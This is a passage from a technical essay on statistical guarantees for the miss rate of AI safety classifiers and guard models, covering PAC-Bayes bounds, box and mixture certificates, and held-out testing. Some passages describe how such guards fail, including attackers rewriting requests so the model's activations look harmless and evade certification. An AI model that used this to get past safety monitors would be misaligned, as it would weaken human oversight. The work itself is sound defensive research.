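Instead of a narrow kernel around every item, a developer can fit one wide Gaussian to all the items of a class. Bendou, Gripon and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model for Predicting Generalization in Few-Shot Classification*, tried this on image classifiers with very few training examples. A network that they had trained on other classes turned each image into 512 features, and a simple classifier assigned new images to the class with the nearest average. For two classes whose centres are a distance r apart, with the same spread σ in every direction, they estimate the error as

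1 − Φ(r / 2σ).

The estimate needs no test images, but measuring r from the training data introduces an optimistic bias. Random errors in the two averages usually increase the measured distance between them, because in high dimension those errors almost never point towards each other. With k examples per class, the squared distance is too large by 2dσ²/k on average. Bendou and colleagues subtract an estimate of this amount.

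They tested the method on 1,000 five-class problems per dataset, using random sampling because the simple formula covers only two classes. With ten or fewer examples per class, the corrected estimate was closer to the true accuracy than leave-one-out cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out one example of each class for testing. On one dataset, the corrected estimate was as accurate with ten examples per class as cross-validation was with 17. Without the correction, the method did poorly.

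Even the corrected formula can greatly underestimate the error for two classes. Suppose σ is 1, the true distance between the class centres is 4, and each class has ten examples with 512 independent features. The measured squared distance is then about 118 instead of 16, so the uncorrected error estimate is practically zero. The correction raises the estimate to 2.3%, which is the error of a classifier that knows the true class centres. The classifier trained on ten examples per class has a noisy boundary and a true error of about 23%. The good results on real images suggest that their features vary in far fewer than 512 independent directions.

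### Boxes and mixtures in the final layer

Kezins and colleagues apply the same idea to safety classifiers. Each of their three classifiers ends in a linear layer followed by a sigmoid, which produces a score between 0 and 1. They trained the classifiers, including the underlying language models, on AEGIS 2.0, an AI safety dataset. To describe harm, they used 10,000 harmful texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hate speech. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to these texts' activations just before the final layer and also enclosed the activations in boxes.

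A box spans the smallest range along each of a set of rotated axes that contains all the activations in a group. The lowest score in a box is at the corner where every coordinate is as unfavourable as possible, so if that corner scores above the threshold, every point in the box does. Kezins and colleagues tried a single box around all 10,000 activations, and several smaller boxes around clusters. For all three classifiers, at both thresholds they tested, the boxes contained points that the classifier would label harmless.

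For the single boxes, this result adds nothing to the scores of the texts themselves. Every classifier missed some of the 10,000 texts even at its pessimistic threshold, so a box that contains all of them must fail. (One of the lowest-scoring texts pairs a list of sexist statements with an unrelated reply about news articles, so it is debatable how harmful the exchange as a whole is.)

A box can also fail when the classifier catches every known harmful text. Suppose the activations vary independently along 768 axes, which is the number of activations in the standard small versions of BERT and GPT-2, and the classifier weights all axes equally. The lowest score among 10,000 texts would typically be about 3.9 standard deviations below the average. The box's worst corner would be about 107 standard deviations below the average, where probably no text falls.

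Large boxes can still leave out new harmful texts. When Kezins and colleagues built single boxes from 9,900 texts and tested them on the other 100, the Llama box contained only 23% of the harmful ones. They attribute this to the classifier spreading its representations of harm widely, but the number of dimensions explains much of it without that assumption. Along any fixed axis, a new text has a 2 in 9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the axes are independent, a new text has an 86% chance of staying inside on all 768 GPT-2 axes, but only a 44% chance on all 4,096 Llama axes. The GPT-2 box contained 83% of the harmful test texts, close to the expected 86%. Fitting the axes to the same 9,900 texts probably lowered the Llama figure further.

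### What the coverage figures count

The Gaussian mixtures give a percentage instead of a pass or fail. A mixture has a few Gaussian components, each with a weight π, a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ. The coverage is the share of the fitted mixture that lies above the classifier's threshold τ. The remainder, which is the modelled miss rate, is

1 − coverage = the sum, over components, of π × Φ( (L − w·μ − b) / √(wᵀΣw) ),

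where L = ln(τ/(1 − τ)) is the threshold on the scale of scores before the sigmoid.

This formula gives the bolstered miss rate of a linear classifier when one component is centered at each harmful item, with weight 1/n and the kernel's covariance matrix. L only shifts the constant b. Kezins and colleagues in effect used one very wide kernel for BERT and three each for GPT-2 and Llama, where bolstering would have used 10,000 narrow ones.

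They chose two thresholds for each classifier, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless ToxiGen texts. The "optimal" threshold maximises recall minus the false alarm rate, and the "pessimistic" one is the zero-miss threshold described earlier.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Recall on 100 harmful texts | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| False alarms on 100 harmless texts | 6% | 25% | 3% |
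| Mixture coverage | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| False alarms at that threshold | 59% | 83% | 3% |
| Mixture coverage at that threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

BERT and GPT-2 reach nearly full coverage at the pessimistic threshold only by flagging most harmless texts as well. A classifier that flagged every text would have 100% coverage.

Coverage at the optimal thresholds also ranks GPT-2 first, although in counts of real texts Llama caught more of the harmful test texts and raised far fewer false alarms. If a fifth of harmful texts really scored below Llama's threshold of 0.80, the chance that 100 random ones would all reach it would be about two in ten billion. Either the 100 test texts were much easier than the other 9,900, or the mixture fits the scores badly.

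Kezins and colleagues used a mixture that ignores correlations between activations, so it plausibly fits Llama poorly. They judged that estimating a full covariance matrix would need far more texts than there are activations. But the coverage formula needs only the mean and variance of the scores within each component. For a single component, they could have computed both directly from the 10,000 scores, without a covariance matrix.

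The BERT mixture has one component with a full covariance matrix, so its coverage depends only on the mean and standard deviation of the scores before the sigmoid. The two published percentages imply that the mean corresponds to a final score of about 0.5, barely above the threshold of 0.48. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 would raise the coverage to at least 71%. The fitted Gaussian is densest around the original threshold, which conflicts with Kezins and colleagues' explanation that the low coverage comes from "a sparsely populated safety margin". Recall on the test texts was 86% at that threshold, so a single Gaussian may also be the wrong shape for BERT's scores.

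Fitting a Gaussian of the wrong shape can also make the estimated miss rate too low. Suppose 95% of harmful texts have pre-sigmoid scores centred at 4 and the other 5% have scores centred at −2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 0. The true miss rate is 4.9%. A single Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance gives 1.2%, even if it is fitted to 10,000 texts that include about 500 from the lower-scoring group. Counting the misses or placing narrow kernels around each text would give nearly the right answer. Ghane and Braga-Neto's theorem requires the smoothing to fade out as data accumulate, and a mixture with a fixed number of components does not meet this condition. Its estimate converges to the true miss rate only if the mixture is the right model, or by luck.

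### What the certificates cover

Kezins and colleagues argue for verification because it can cover infinitely many points at once, while red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful content past a system, can rule out only the attacks that were tried. Text has no natural notion of a small neighbourhood, so they work with activations, where similar texts tend to lie close together. The method needs little compute, about four GPU-hours for all the training and verification, and no change to the classifier. Anyone with access to the model and the texts can reproduce the result.

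The mixture certificate does not cover harmful text that the fitted mixture describes badly or not at all. Kezins and colleagues state that it excludes harms absent from their texts, such as help with weapons or self-harm. They also note that they verify only the final layer. If an attacker rewrites a harmful request so that the language model's activations resemble those of a harmless one, the activations leave the fitted region and the certificate no longer applies.

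A box that passed would support the stronger claim that the classifier flags every text whose activations fall inside it, including texts written by an attacker. To get a limit on the miss rate from this, we would also need to estimate how often harmful texts fall inside the box, using a sample of harmful texts that were not used to build it. The classifier would flag every sampled text inside the box and perhaps some outside it, so counting the flagged texts directly would give a limit at least as low.

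Kezins and colleagues already had such a sample for their classifiers. At least 9,900 of the 10,000 ToxiGen texts were not used to train the classifiers or set the thresholds. If these texts were independent draws, adding 1.2 percentage points to the share that scored below the threshold would give an upper limit on the miss rate for ToxiGen-like hate speech at 95% confidence, with no Gaussian assumption.

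## Training-data guarantees that do not use VC dimension

The counts in the previous sections treated all the classifiers that training might have produced alike, so the guarantee for a guard model with eight billion weights had to cover absurd settings of those weights as well as plausible ones. A developer can usually guess beforehand roughly where training will end up, for instance close to the starting model. PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") use a good guess to give a tighter limit. They are the strongest argument that training data can certify a neural network, and in 2026 researchers used them to get informative limits for fine-tuned guard models.

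### A prior, a posterior and a penalty

The method has three steps.

1. Before seeing the data, the developer spreads a total probability of one over all the classifiers that training could produce. This distribution is the prior, P.
2. The developer trains in any way they like and describes the result as a second distribution, the posterior Q. It may cover many classifiers or put all its weight on one.
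3. The developer computes the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is the average of ln(Q/P) over classifiers drawn from Q. It is zero if Q equals P, and it grows as Q moves towards classifiers that P considered unlikely.

Let r̂ be the average training-set miss rate of classifiers drawn from Q, measured on n harmful items, and let r be their average true miss rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

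kl(r̂‖r) ≤ [KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n,

where kl(a‖b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two rates are. The largest r that satisfies the inequality is the upper limit. Researchers normally state the bound for overall error. As with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality, it also holds for the miss rate if n counts only harmful items.

In the first section's example, a developer picks the best of 1,000 candidate classifiers on 50 harmful items and sees two misses, although the true miss rate is 20%. If the prior gives each candidate a probability of 1/1,000, the divergence for the chosen one is ln 1,000, or 6.9. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on its miss rate is then 32%, which is valid and much less misleading than the observed 4%.

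Suppose the developer had instead put half of the prior on one favourite and shared the rest among the others. The limit would fall to 22% if training picked the favourite and rise only to 33% if it picked another candidate. When Q is a single classifier h, the bound in effect gives h a share P(h) of the permitted 5% chance of failure, and a larger share allows a tighter limit. The shares add up to 5% whichever classifier training picks, so a bad guess loosens the limit but does not invalidate it.

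A good prior is hard to choose for a large network. Suppose the prior for each weight is a Gaussian around its starting value, and training moves the centre by half a standard deviation without changing the spread. Each weight then adds 0.125 to the divergence, so eight billion weights add one billion. With a million harmful examples, the upper limit on the miss rate is then practically 100%.

### Randomised networks and priors that have seen data

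Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, got informative upper limits on error for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. They sorted the MNIST digits into two classes, trained a network in the usual way, and then searched for a wide Gaussian distribution around the trained weights from which randomly drawn networks still classified well. The limits on overall error were 16–22%, against about 3% from held-out data. They centred the prior on the network's random starting weights, so it did not depend on any data or earlier training.

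Their limit covers a randomised classifier that draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction. A majority vote over many draws has at most twice the average error, because the vote is wrong only when at least half of the draws are wrong. Neither limit covers the single network that a developer would normally deploy.

Later work trained networks to minimise the bound directly. In *PAC-Bayes with Backprop* (2019), the bounds were close to the test error on MNIST but three times the test error in early trials on CIFAR-10. María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues extended the approach in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020). Their "risk certificate" is a PAC-Bayes bound on the overall error of a randomised network. They trained the prior on part of the training data and computed the bound from the rest. The best certificates were about 1.5% for MNIST and 17% for CIFAR-10.

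Training the prior on data is legitimate as long as that data doesn't also count towards n. But if the posterior barely moves from such a prior, the remaining data works almost like a held-out test set. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) makes this criticism of the CIFAR-10 results, calling the method equivalent to a train–test split with added complexity. It also finds the best PAC-Bayes limits for neural networks much looser than estimates from ordinary train–test splits.

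Newer figures support the criticism. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) trained priors for CIFAR-10 on 60% or 70% of the available training set. The posterior's divergence from the prior averaged 1.62, about the same as for choosing one of five classifiers fixed in advance. The certified error was 14%, but nearly all the learning had happened on data excluded from the bound.

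### Paying by the bit

A prior can also favour classifiers with short descriptions. Suppose each classifier has its own string of bits, and no string is the beginning of another. If a classifier with a B-bit string gets probability 2^(−B), the probabilities sum to at most one. The divergence for a single classifier is then B ln 2. The count for 16-bit weights in the section on VC dimension is the special case in which all strings are equally long.

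If a classifier catches all its harmful training items, certifying a miss rate of at most 5% takes about 13.5 harmful examples per bit of the classifier's description, plus 58. A 100-bit description needs about 1,400 harmful examples, and a million-bit description needs about 13.5 million. These bounds apply to a single, non-random classifier, but only to the compressed version.

Researchers first tried this on image classifiers. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) reports upper limits on the error of compressed networks on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and calls them "far from tight". A sharp limit would have required a network of about 30 kilobytes, roughly a tenth of the size the method achieved. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues went further in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) by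 training the network along only a small number of directions and coarsely rounding the trained values. On CIFAR-10, they certified an overall error of at most about 58% with a prior that had seen no data, and about 17% after training the prior on part of the training set.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi et al., 2023) applied compression to language models. It showed that a compressed model the size of GPT-2 gets its first guess at the next token wrong at most 96.4% of the time, compared with a limit of 100% for the uncompressed model. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) then obtained non-vacuous limits for models as large as LLaMA2-70B by treating each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This gave a much larger sample and allowed milder compression. Both papers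 bound the loss in predicting text, so they don't limit the error of a classifier built from the same model.

*Position* (2025) argues that many measures of generalisation in deep learning are fragile, and it questions what the tight compression limits measure. Ordinary networks often reach near-zero training error, but their compressed versions can have much higher training error, so the limit may reflect the compression scheme more than the original network. In the paper's tests, the divergence also stayed nearly flat as the training set grew, although one might expect harder-to-fit data to need longer descriptions. Neither objection invalidates a limit on the compressed classifier, which a developer can deploy, but both count against treating that limit as evidence about the uncompressed one.

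### Fine-tuning a guard model with 80 bits

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) applied the compression argument to safety classifiers in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*. They fine-tuned five guard models from the Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard families, with 0.6 to 8 billion weights, on four safety benchmarks. The original weights were fixed before the experiment, so they count as part of the code, and only the fine-tuning takes bits to describe.

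They shortened that description with LoRA-GT. In its smallest version, training adjusts one number per layer, and fixed random matrices turn this number into changes to all the layer's linear modules. Each number is then rounded to −s, 0 or s, where the scale s is the same for the whole model. For the eight-billion-weight Llama Guard 3, which has 32 layers, the numbers take 64 bits and the scale takes 16. The random seed and some bookkeeping add a little more.

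The table gives the range across the five models for overall error on each benchmark and for the certified limit at 95% confidence. Lamb and colleagues computed each limit on the same items they used for fine-tuning.

| Benchmark | Training items | Test error, ordinary LoRA | Test error, LoRA-GT | Certified limit, LoRA-GT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 8.7–11.2% | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
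| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 8.0–11.6% | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 10.6–11.8% | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 14.0–14.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

On BeaverTails, the limits were within two percentage points of the test error. For ordinary LoRA, which made fewer errors on every benchmark, the limit was always 100%. Its descriptions on BeaverTails took between 0.8 and 28 million bits. The size of the guard model mattered much less than the length of the description.

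These are real certificates for the compressed classifier, which a developer could deploy as is. Lamb and colleagues set no data aside, and the theorem allows any training method. But as with probes, the guard model must not have learned from the certification examples beforehand. Lamb and colleagues say they are not aware that the models' training data included the benchmarks, which is weaker than knowing that it did not.

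The certificates hold only for the benchmark's distribution. If the system prompt, the mix of users or the model that writes the responses changes, the limit has to be recomputed on newly labelled items.

These guarantees bound overall error and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the correct label. If half the items in BeaverTails were unsafe, the best limit on overall error, 16.9%, would limit the miss rate only to 33.8%, because every error could be a miss. Applying the theorem to the unsafe items alone avoids this doubling.

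Suppose the complete description, including a 16-bit threshold, takes 130 bits. About 1,800 harmful training examples would then be enough to certify a miss rate of at most 5%, provided the classifier catches all of them. Given the error rates in the table, catching all of them would probably require a low threshold and cause many false alarms. If the classifier missed 10% of the harmful training examples, about 8,500 would be enough to certify a miss rate of at most 15%. Ordinary LoRA would need at least 10.8 million harmful examples to certify 5%, even with no training misses.

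Lamb and colleagues compared their training-data limits with limits from held-out data. The training-data limit was tighter when they held out very little, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida. The held-out limit became tighter when they held out about 10% of the items on Egida (roughly 80 items) and OpenAI Moderation, and about 1% on Aegis (roughly 290 items). On BeaverTails, the two limits stayed within three percentage points of each other.

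These small numbers are less surprising because the description is so short. A guard model used without fine-tuning would need zero bits, and all the labelled items would be an ordinary held-out sample. Eighty bits of fine-tuning is close to that case. The original guard model supplies most of the ability to recognise harm, and the new examples mainly test it.

A developer could also adapt a guard model by rewriting its instructions. A 20-token instruction chosen freely from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 332 bits to encode, so establishing the 5% limit on the miss rate would require about 4,500 harmful examples if the model caught them all. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) points out that the number of possible prompts can make such limits vacuous when data are scarce, and proposes more informative priors. If a language model fixed in advance could encode the instruction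 at four bits per token, about 1,100 examples would be enough.

### From a certified model to the unmodified one

A developer may want to deploy the larger, uncompressed classifier because it makes fewer errors. Bazinet and colleagues put an upper limit on its error by certifying a simpler surrogate, running both classifiers on fresh unlabelled items and counting how often their answers differ. The larger classifier's overall error is at most the surrogate's error plus the rate of disagreement, and an exact binomial calculation turns the count into an upper limit on that rate. The larger classifier can have any architecture and can be trained in any way that doesn't use the fresh items.

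For a standard image network with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10, a compressed surrogate gave an upper limit on error of 35%, at 99% confidence, and a randomised surrogate gave 28%. The tightest limit, 17%, came from training the surrogate on a random subset of the data and testing it on the held-out remainder.

Bazinet and colleagues also tested two text classifiers, built from DistilBERT and GPT-2, on Amazon reviews labelled as positive or negative. They trained a surrogate to imitate each classifier and used it to certify overall error rates below 50%, the level of random guessing. They reserved 85% of the training data for measuring disagreement between surrogate and classifier, which still left about 500,000 labelled reviews.

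Unlabelled data is much less useful for the miss rate. The target's miss rate can exceed the surrogate's by as much as the share of harmful items that the surrogate flags and the target passes. Measuring that share requires knowing which of the fresh items are harmful. Without labels, a developer would have to assume that every disagreement could be on a harmful item. If one message in 2,000 is harmful, a disagreement rate of 0.01% could add 20 percentage points to the miss rate.

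### Stability and private training

Algorithmic stability is a property of the training procedure rather than the family of classifiers. If replacing one training item never changes the loss on any item by more than ε, the true loss exceeds the training loss by at most ε on average. This is because each training item would be a new item for a classifier trained with a replacement for that item, and the two classifiers' losses on it differ by at most ε.

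Proving that a neural network's training is stable usually requires assumptions that the training doesn't meet. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, compute the stability instead. At each training step, their software computes an interval for every weight that contains all the values the weight could reach if up to k training items were replaced. From these intervals they calculate how much the loss could change. With their default setting, extending the result from one observed dataset to the average over all datasets multiplies the bound by about 3.9 at 95% confidence.

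The experiments tested the method on classification heads for hate speech on Twitter, trained on text representations from three small language models. The resulting bounds were much tighter than earlier ones with the same guarantees, and limiting the influence of individual examples more strongly made them tighter still. The analysis treats the language model as a fixed source of features, so it covers only the head. The intervals become too wide as networks get deeper or train for longer. One version of the bound also needs a separate validation sample.

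The larger problem for certifying a miss rate is that the bound limits the average gap in cross-entropy loss over many possible training sets, whereas a certificate concerns the one classifier the developer has. The miss count is also unstable, because each example's contribution jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold.

Differentially private training avoids that jump by making the classifier random. The usual method limits the size of each example's effect on every training step and adds noise. It guarantees that replacing one example multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small additional probability δ. Applied to the event that the classifier misses a particular harmful item, this gives

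average true miss rate ≤ e^ε × average training-set miss rate + δ.

With ε = 1 and an average training-set miss rate of 2%, the average true miss rate is at most about 5.4%. With ε = 3, the limit is about 20 times the training-set rate, or 40%. Other differential privacy results give limits that hold with high probability for a single training run, but they keep the true miss rate within a few percentage points of the training-set rate only when ε is well below 1. The noise needed for such a small ε can substantially increase the classifier's errors, particularly when there are few harmful examples. Developers seldom train safety classifiers with differential privacy, so getting the guarantee would usually require training a different classifier.

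### Mislabelling examples on purpose

Saurabh Garg and colleagues proposed a different check in *RATT: Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Guarantee Generalization* (2021). They give random labels to a batch of unlabelled items and train the network on these together with the correctly labelled data. If the network learns the correct labels but largely fails to fit the random ones, it has not simply memorised its data.

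For two classes, half of the random labels are wrong by chance. Fitting a wrong label means misclassifying the item, and training encourages the network to do exactly that. So the network should misclassify these items at least as often as it misclassifies new ones. This leads to

true error ≤ error on clean training data + 1 − 2 × error on randomly labelled data,

plus an allowance for sampling. If the error is 1% on the clean data and 48% on the random labels, the limit is 5% before the allowance. If the network also memorises the random labels, the limit exceeds 100%. Large networks can do this, as the experiments of Zhang and colleagues showed, so the method depends on stopping training early or otherwise restraining the fit.

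Garg and colleagues prove the result for a procedure that minimises the number of training errors. For neural networks, they also assume that a network fits the wrong labels it was trained on at least as well as it would fit wrong labels on new items. They support this assumption with experiments.

Randomly labelling ordinary traffic would reveal little about misses, since hardly any of the items would be harmful. A developer could adapt the idea by labelling known harmful items as harmless. Under the same assumption, the share of these items that the trained classifier passes is an upper estimate of its miss rate. If it passes 2% of 300 relabelled items, adding a standard sampling allowance of seven percentage points gives an upper limit of 9% on the miss rate at 95% confidence.

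But this uses up 300 labelled harmful items and trains the classifier on them with wrong labels. Holding out the same items would support a limit on the miss rate without assuming anything about how the network treats wrong labels. RATT is more attractive for overall error, where unlabelled data can replace labelled data.

### Why no limit is tight for every distribution

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) that uniform convergence bounds can be nearly vacuous even when they cover only the accurate classifiers that training produces on typical data.

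The averaging classifier from the section on experiments illustrates this argument. With class centres at a distance of 10 from the origin, 100,000 features and 100 training items, the classifier has a true error of about 0.1%. Reflecting every training item through the centre of its class produces a dataset exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric. Yet the original classifier mislabels all 100 reflected items, because it has absorbed the noise in the originals and the reflection reverses that noise. A bound that covers this classifier and all typical datasets at once must therefore allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points between the error on a dataset and the true error.

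In this example, the error on the reflected data is far above the true error, and a certificate can safely overestimate the error. Nagarajan and Kolter's result is therefore a serious obstacle for methods that bound the gap in both directions, as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality does, but it does not rule out a useful one-sided bound.

Michael Gastpar and colleagues proved a broader result in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2024), for networks flexible enough that the training data leave most of the labelling undetermined. Suppose such a network fits all its training labels. Its true error is zero if the correct labels of new items agree with its outputs, but about 50% if those labels are assigned by coin flip. The training set and the trained network can be identical in both cases, so an upper limit on the error calculated from them alone is also the same.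 That limit is therefore either false in the second case or about 50 points too high in the first.

Knowing the training algorithm helps only partly. Gastpar and colleagues prove that if an algorithm learns well across many distributions in this setting, no bound can be tight for that algorithm on all of them.

PAC-Bayes bounds are compatible with this result because they don't have to be tight in every case. There are at most 2^100 classifiers with 100-bit descriptions, so the chance that any of them matches 1,000 coin-flip labels is at most 2^(−900). If one matches 1,000 real labels, coin flips are no longer a credible explanation for those labels. The bound is low when a short description is enough to fit the labels and high otherwise, but it is valid in both cases. Ordinary fine-tuning can set millions of bits, so it can match 1,000 labels in either case.

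Training data can therefore certify the miss rate of a large guard model if the original model was final before anyone drew the harmful examples, about a hundred bits of fine-tuning are enough, and the developer has several thousand harmful examples. Published bounds do not cover a guard model trained in full on those examples, or an ordinary LoRA version at realistic sample sizes. If the developer doesn't know whether the original model was trained on those examples, even the 80-bit version has no valid certificate.

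## What a held-out sample certifies and what it costs

A developer who can't find out which texts the original model was trained on can still collect new harmful examples once the classifier is final. Those examples had no influence on the classifier, so a certificate based on them doesn't require a prior, a bit count or a VC dimension.

### One fixed classifier

Suppose the classifier and its threshold are final and the true miss rate is r. Somebody then draws m harmful items at random from the traffic the classifier will face. It misses each item with probability r, independently of the others, so the number of misses K has a binomial distribution:

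P(K ≤ k) = the sum, for j from 0 to k, of (m choose j) × r^j × (1 − r)^(m − j).

A small number of misses becomes less likely as r increases. After seeing k misses, the developer finds the value of r at which the probability of k or fewer misses is exactly 5%. That value is the upper limit at 95% confidence. Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the method in 1934.

The limit falls below the true miss rate only if the classifier misses so few cases in the test set that the probability of missing that few or fewer was under 5%. So this happens with at most one test set in twenty, whatever the true miss rate is.

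The classifier affects this calculation only through r, so for a given r the same number of examples is enough for a small probe, a guard model with eight billion weights or a nearest-neighbour rule with infinite VC dimension. This bound has to cover only the trained classifier, whereas the earlier bounds had to cover every classifier that training might have produced. For the 16-bit guard model with no misses, the requirement for a 5% limit falls from 1.7 × 10¹² training examples to 59 held-out ones.

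If the classifier misses nothing, the limit u satisfies (1 − u)^m = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/m), or roughly 3/m. The last column of the table assumes that one exchange in 10,000 is harmful.

| Upper limit on miss rate | Harmful examples, no misses | One miss | Five misses | Random exchanges to label, no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 208 | 590,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 1,049 | 3 million |
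| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 | about 10,500 | 30 million |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | about 105,000 | 300 million |

The same method applies to a larger sample with some misses. If a classifier misses 10 of 1,000 harmful items, the observed miss rate is 1% and the upper limit is 1.7%.

The smallest samples suit only classifiers that are much better than the limit. A classifier with a true miss rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of catching all 299 items, so it would usually fail a test for a 1% limit even though it meets that limit. With 1,049 items and five misses allowed, its chance of passing rises to 57%.

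The items must also be independent. Suppose a developer writes 30 templates and generates ten prompts from each, and the classifier treats all prompts from one template alike. The 300 prompts then carry only as much information as 30, and if the classifier misses none of them, the upper limit on its miss rate is 9.5% instead of 1%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests that count a chatbot's harmful outputs. If 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, produce no harmful outputs, the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% fall by only 23%. Even 100,000 independent prompts with no harmful outputs can't halve the odds of a given harm rate against a rate half as high if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. The calculation is the same for a classifier's misses. Kaur recommends tests that a bad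 system is much more likely to fail than a good one, since these need far fewer trials. Such tests can expose a weak classifier, but a miss rate on specially chosen attacks doesn't give a limit for ordinary harmful traffic.

### What rare harm does to the cost

If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample has to contain about 30 million exchanges to include 2,995 harmful ones. Somebody has to label every exchange in the sample, which takes about 250,000 hours at 30 seconds each.

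Reviewing only the flagged exchanges measures precision but gives no information about misses, however many exchanges the reviewers read, because a miss is by definition an exchange that the classifier did not flag. Many developers already have staff who do this kind of review, and it takes far less work than reviewing unflagged exchanges as well.

Stratified sampling is a compromise in which the developer divides the traffic into strata, usually by the classifier's score, labels a larger share of the exchanges in strata where harm is more likely, and weights each stratum's results by its size. In the following example, 10 million exchanges include 1,000 harmful ones, and the classifier misses 50 of them.

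| Stratum | Exchanges | Harmful | Labelled | Harmful found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100,000 | 950 | 100,000 | 950 |
| Passed, score just below the threshold | 100,000 | 40 | 100,000 | 40 |
| Passed, low score | 9,800,000 | 10 | 300,000 | 0 |

The estimated miss rate is 40 out of 990, or 4.0%, which is close to the true 5%. But finding no harmful exchanges among 300,000 low-scoring ones is compatible with a rate of one in 100,000, which would mean another 98 misses. The upper limit is therefore 138 out of 1,088, or 12.7%. A simple random sample of 500,000 exchanges would contain about 50 harmful ones, and if the classifier missed two of those, the upper limit would be 12.1%. Stratification makes the estimate more precise but doesn't improve the guarantee. Stratification would help a great deal if the developer could assume that low-scoring exchanges are harmless, but the test has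 to establish that.

The other way to save labels is to collect harmful items directly, for example from red-teamers or user reports. The developer then needs 2,995 harmful items instead of 30 million exchanges. The resulting limit on the miss rate applies only to harmful items from that source, which may be easier or harder to catch than those in real traffic.

### Reuse, small samples and scarce labels

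Ghane and Braga-Neto motivate generalized resubstitution partly by the weaknesses of test sets. They argue that, strictly speaking, a developer can use a test set only once, and that estimates from small test sets vary a lot, so accurate testing requires plenty of cheap labels. These objections are sound, but they don't show that training-set error can certify a miss rate, and each has at least a partial remedy.

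Reusing the held-out sample is the most serious problem. A developer who tests a classifier, changes it in response to the result and tests it again on the same items has started to train on the test set. In practice this seems to do less damage than one might expect. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image benchmarks that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. Classifiers were less accurate on the new images, but the study attributes this to slightly harder images, not to reuse. Each percentage point of accuracy gained on the old test set corresponded to more than one on the new. *Generalized Resubstitution for Regression Error Estimation* cites this study for the phrase "training to the test data", although the study's results are evidence against such an effect.

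*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) likewise reports that overfitting from reuse was "limited to non-existent" on these large image benchmarks, and suggests that the similarity between models explains this. But a set of 299 harmful prompts is much easier to overfit.

The safest remedy is to draw a fresh sample for every certificate. If that takes too many examples, the developer can split the permitted 5% chance of failure among several tests on the same sample. With N candidates fixed in advance, each test is allowed a 5%/N chance of failure (the Bonferroni correction). To certify a miss rate of at most 5% for a classifier that misses nothing in the sample, the developer needs 59 harmful examples if there is one candidate, 117 if there are 20, and 194 if there are 1,000. The developer from the first section, who picked the best of 1,000 classifiers on 50 training items,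 could have certified a good one with fewer than 200 held-out items.

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use this correction for guard models whose developers adjust only the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what to block. Their first method, CPS, works as follows:

1. Generate a pool of candidate prompts from training data alone.
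2. Run every candidate on held-out malicious items and compute its binomial limit at the corrected level.
3. Discard candidates whose limit exceeds the target miss rate.
4. From the rest, choose the one that lets through the most harmless requests.

If no candidate passes, the method returns none. A second method, CRISP, uses test results to write better prompts, so the candidates are no longer fixed in advance. It first computes a limit from the training data. If that limit is above the target, CRISP does not use the held-out items. Otherwise it checks the limit against them and reports only that the check passed or, if it failed, a rounded figure. Every check and every failure uses part of the error budget, and the search stops when the held-out set can no longer support a valid answer. On four datasets of attacks, such as prompt injection and attempts to extract confidential information,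 the selected prompts consistently stayed within the target on separate test data.

REUSE, a method from *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), reveals only whether each new version passed and divides the error budget among all possible sequences of these pass-or-fail decisions. Each decision at most doubles the number of sequences. With equal shares, each decision therefore adds about 13.5 to the number of harmful examples needed for a 5% limit with no misses, the same as one bit of a classifier's description in the previous section. Twenty rounds of testing and revision would require 329 harmful examples.

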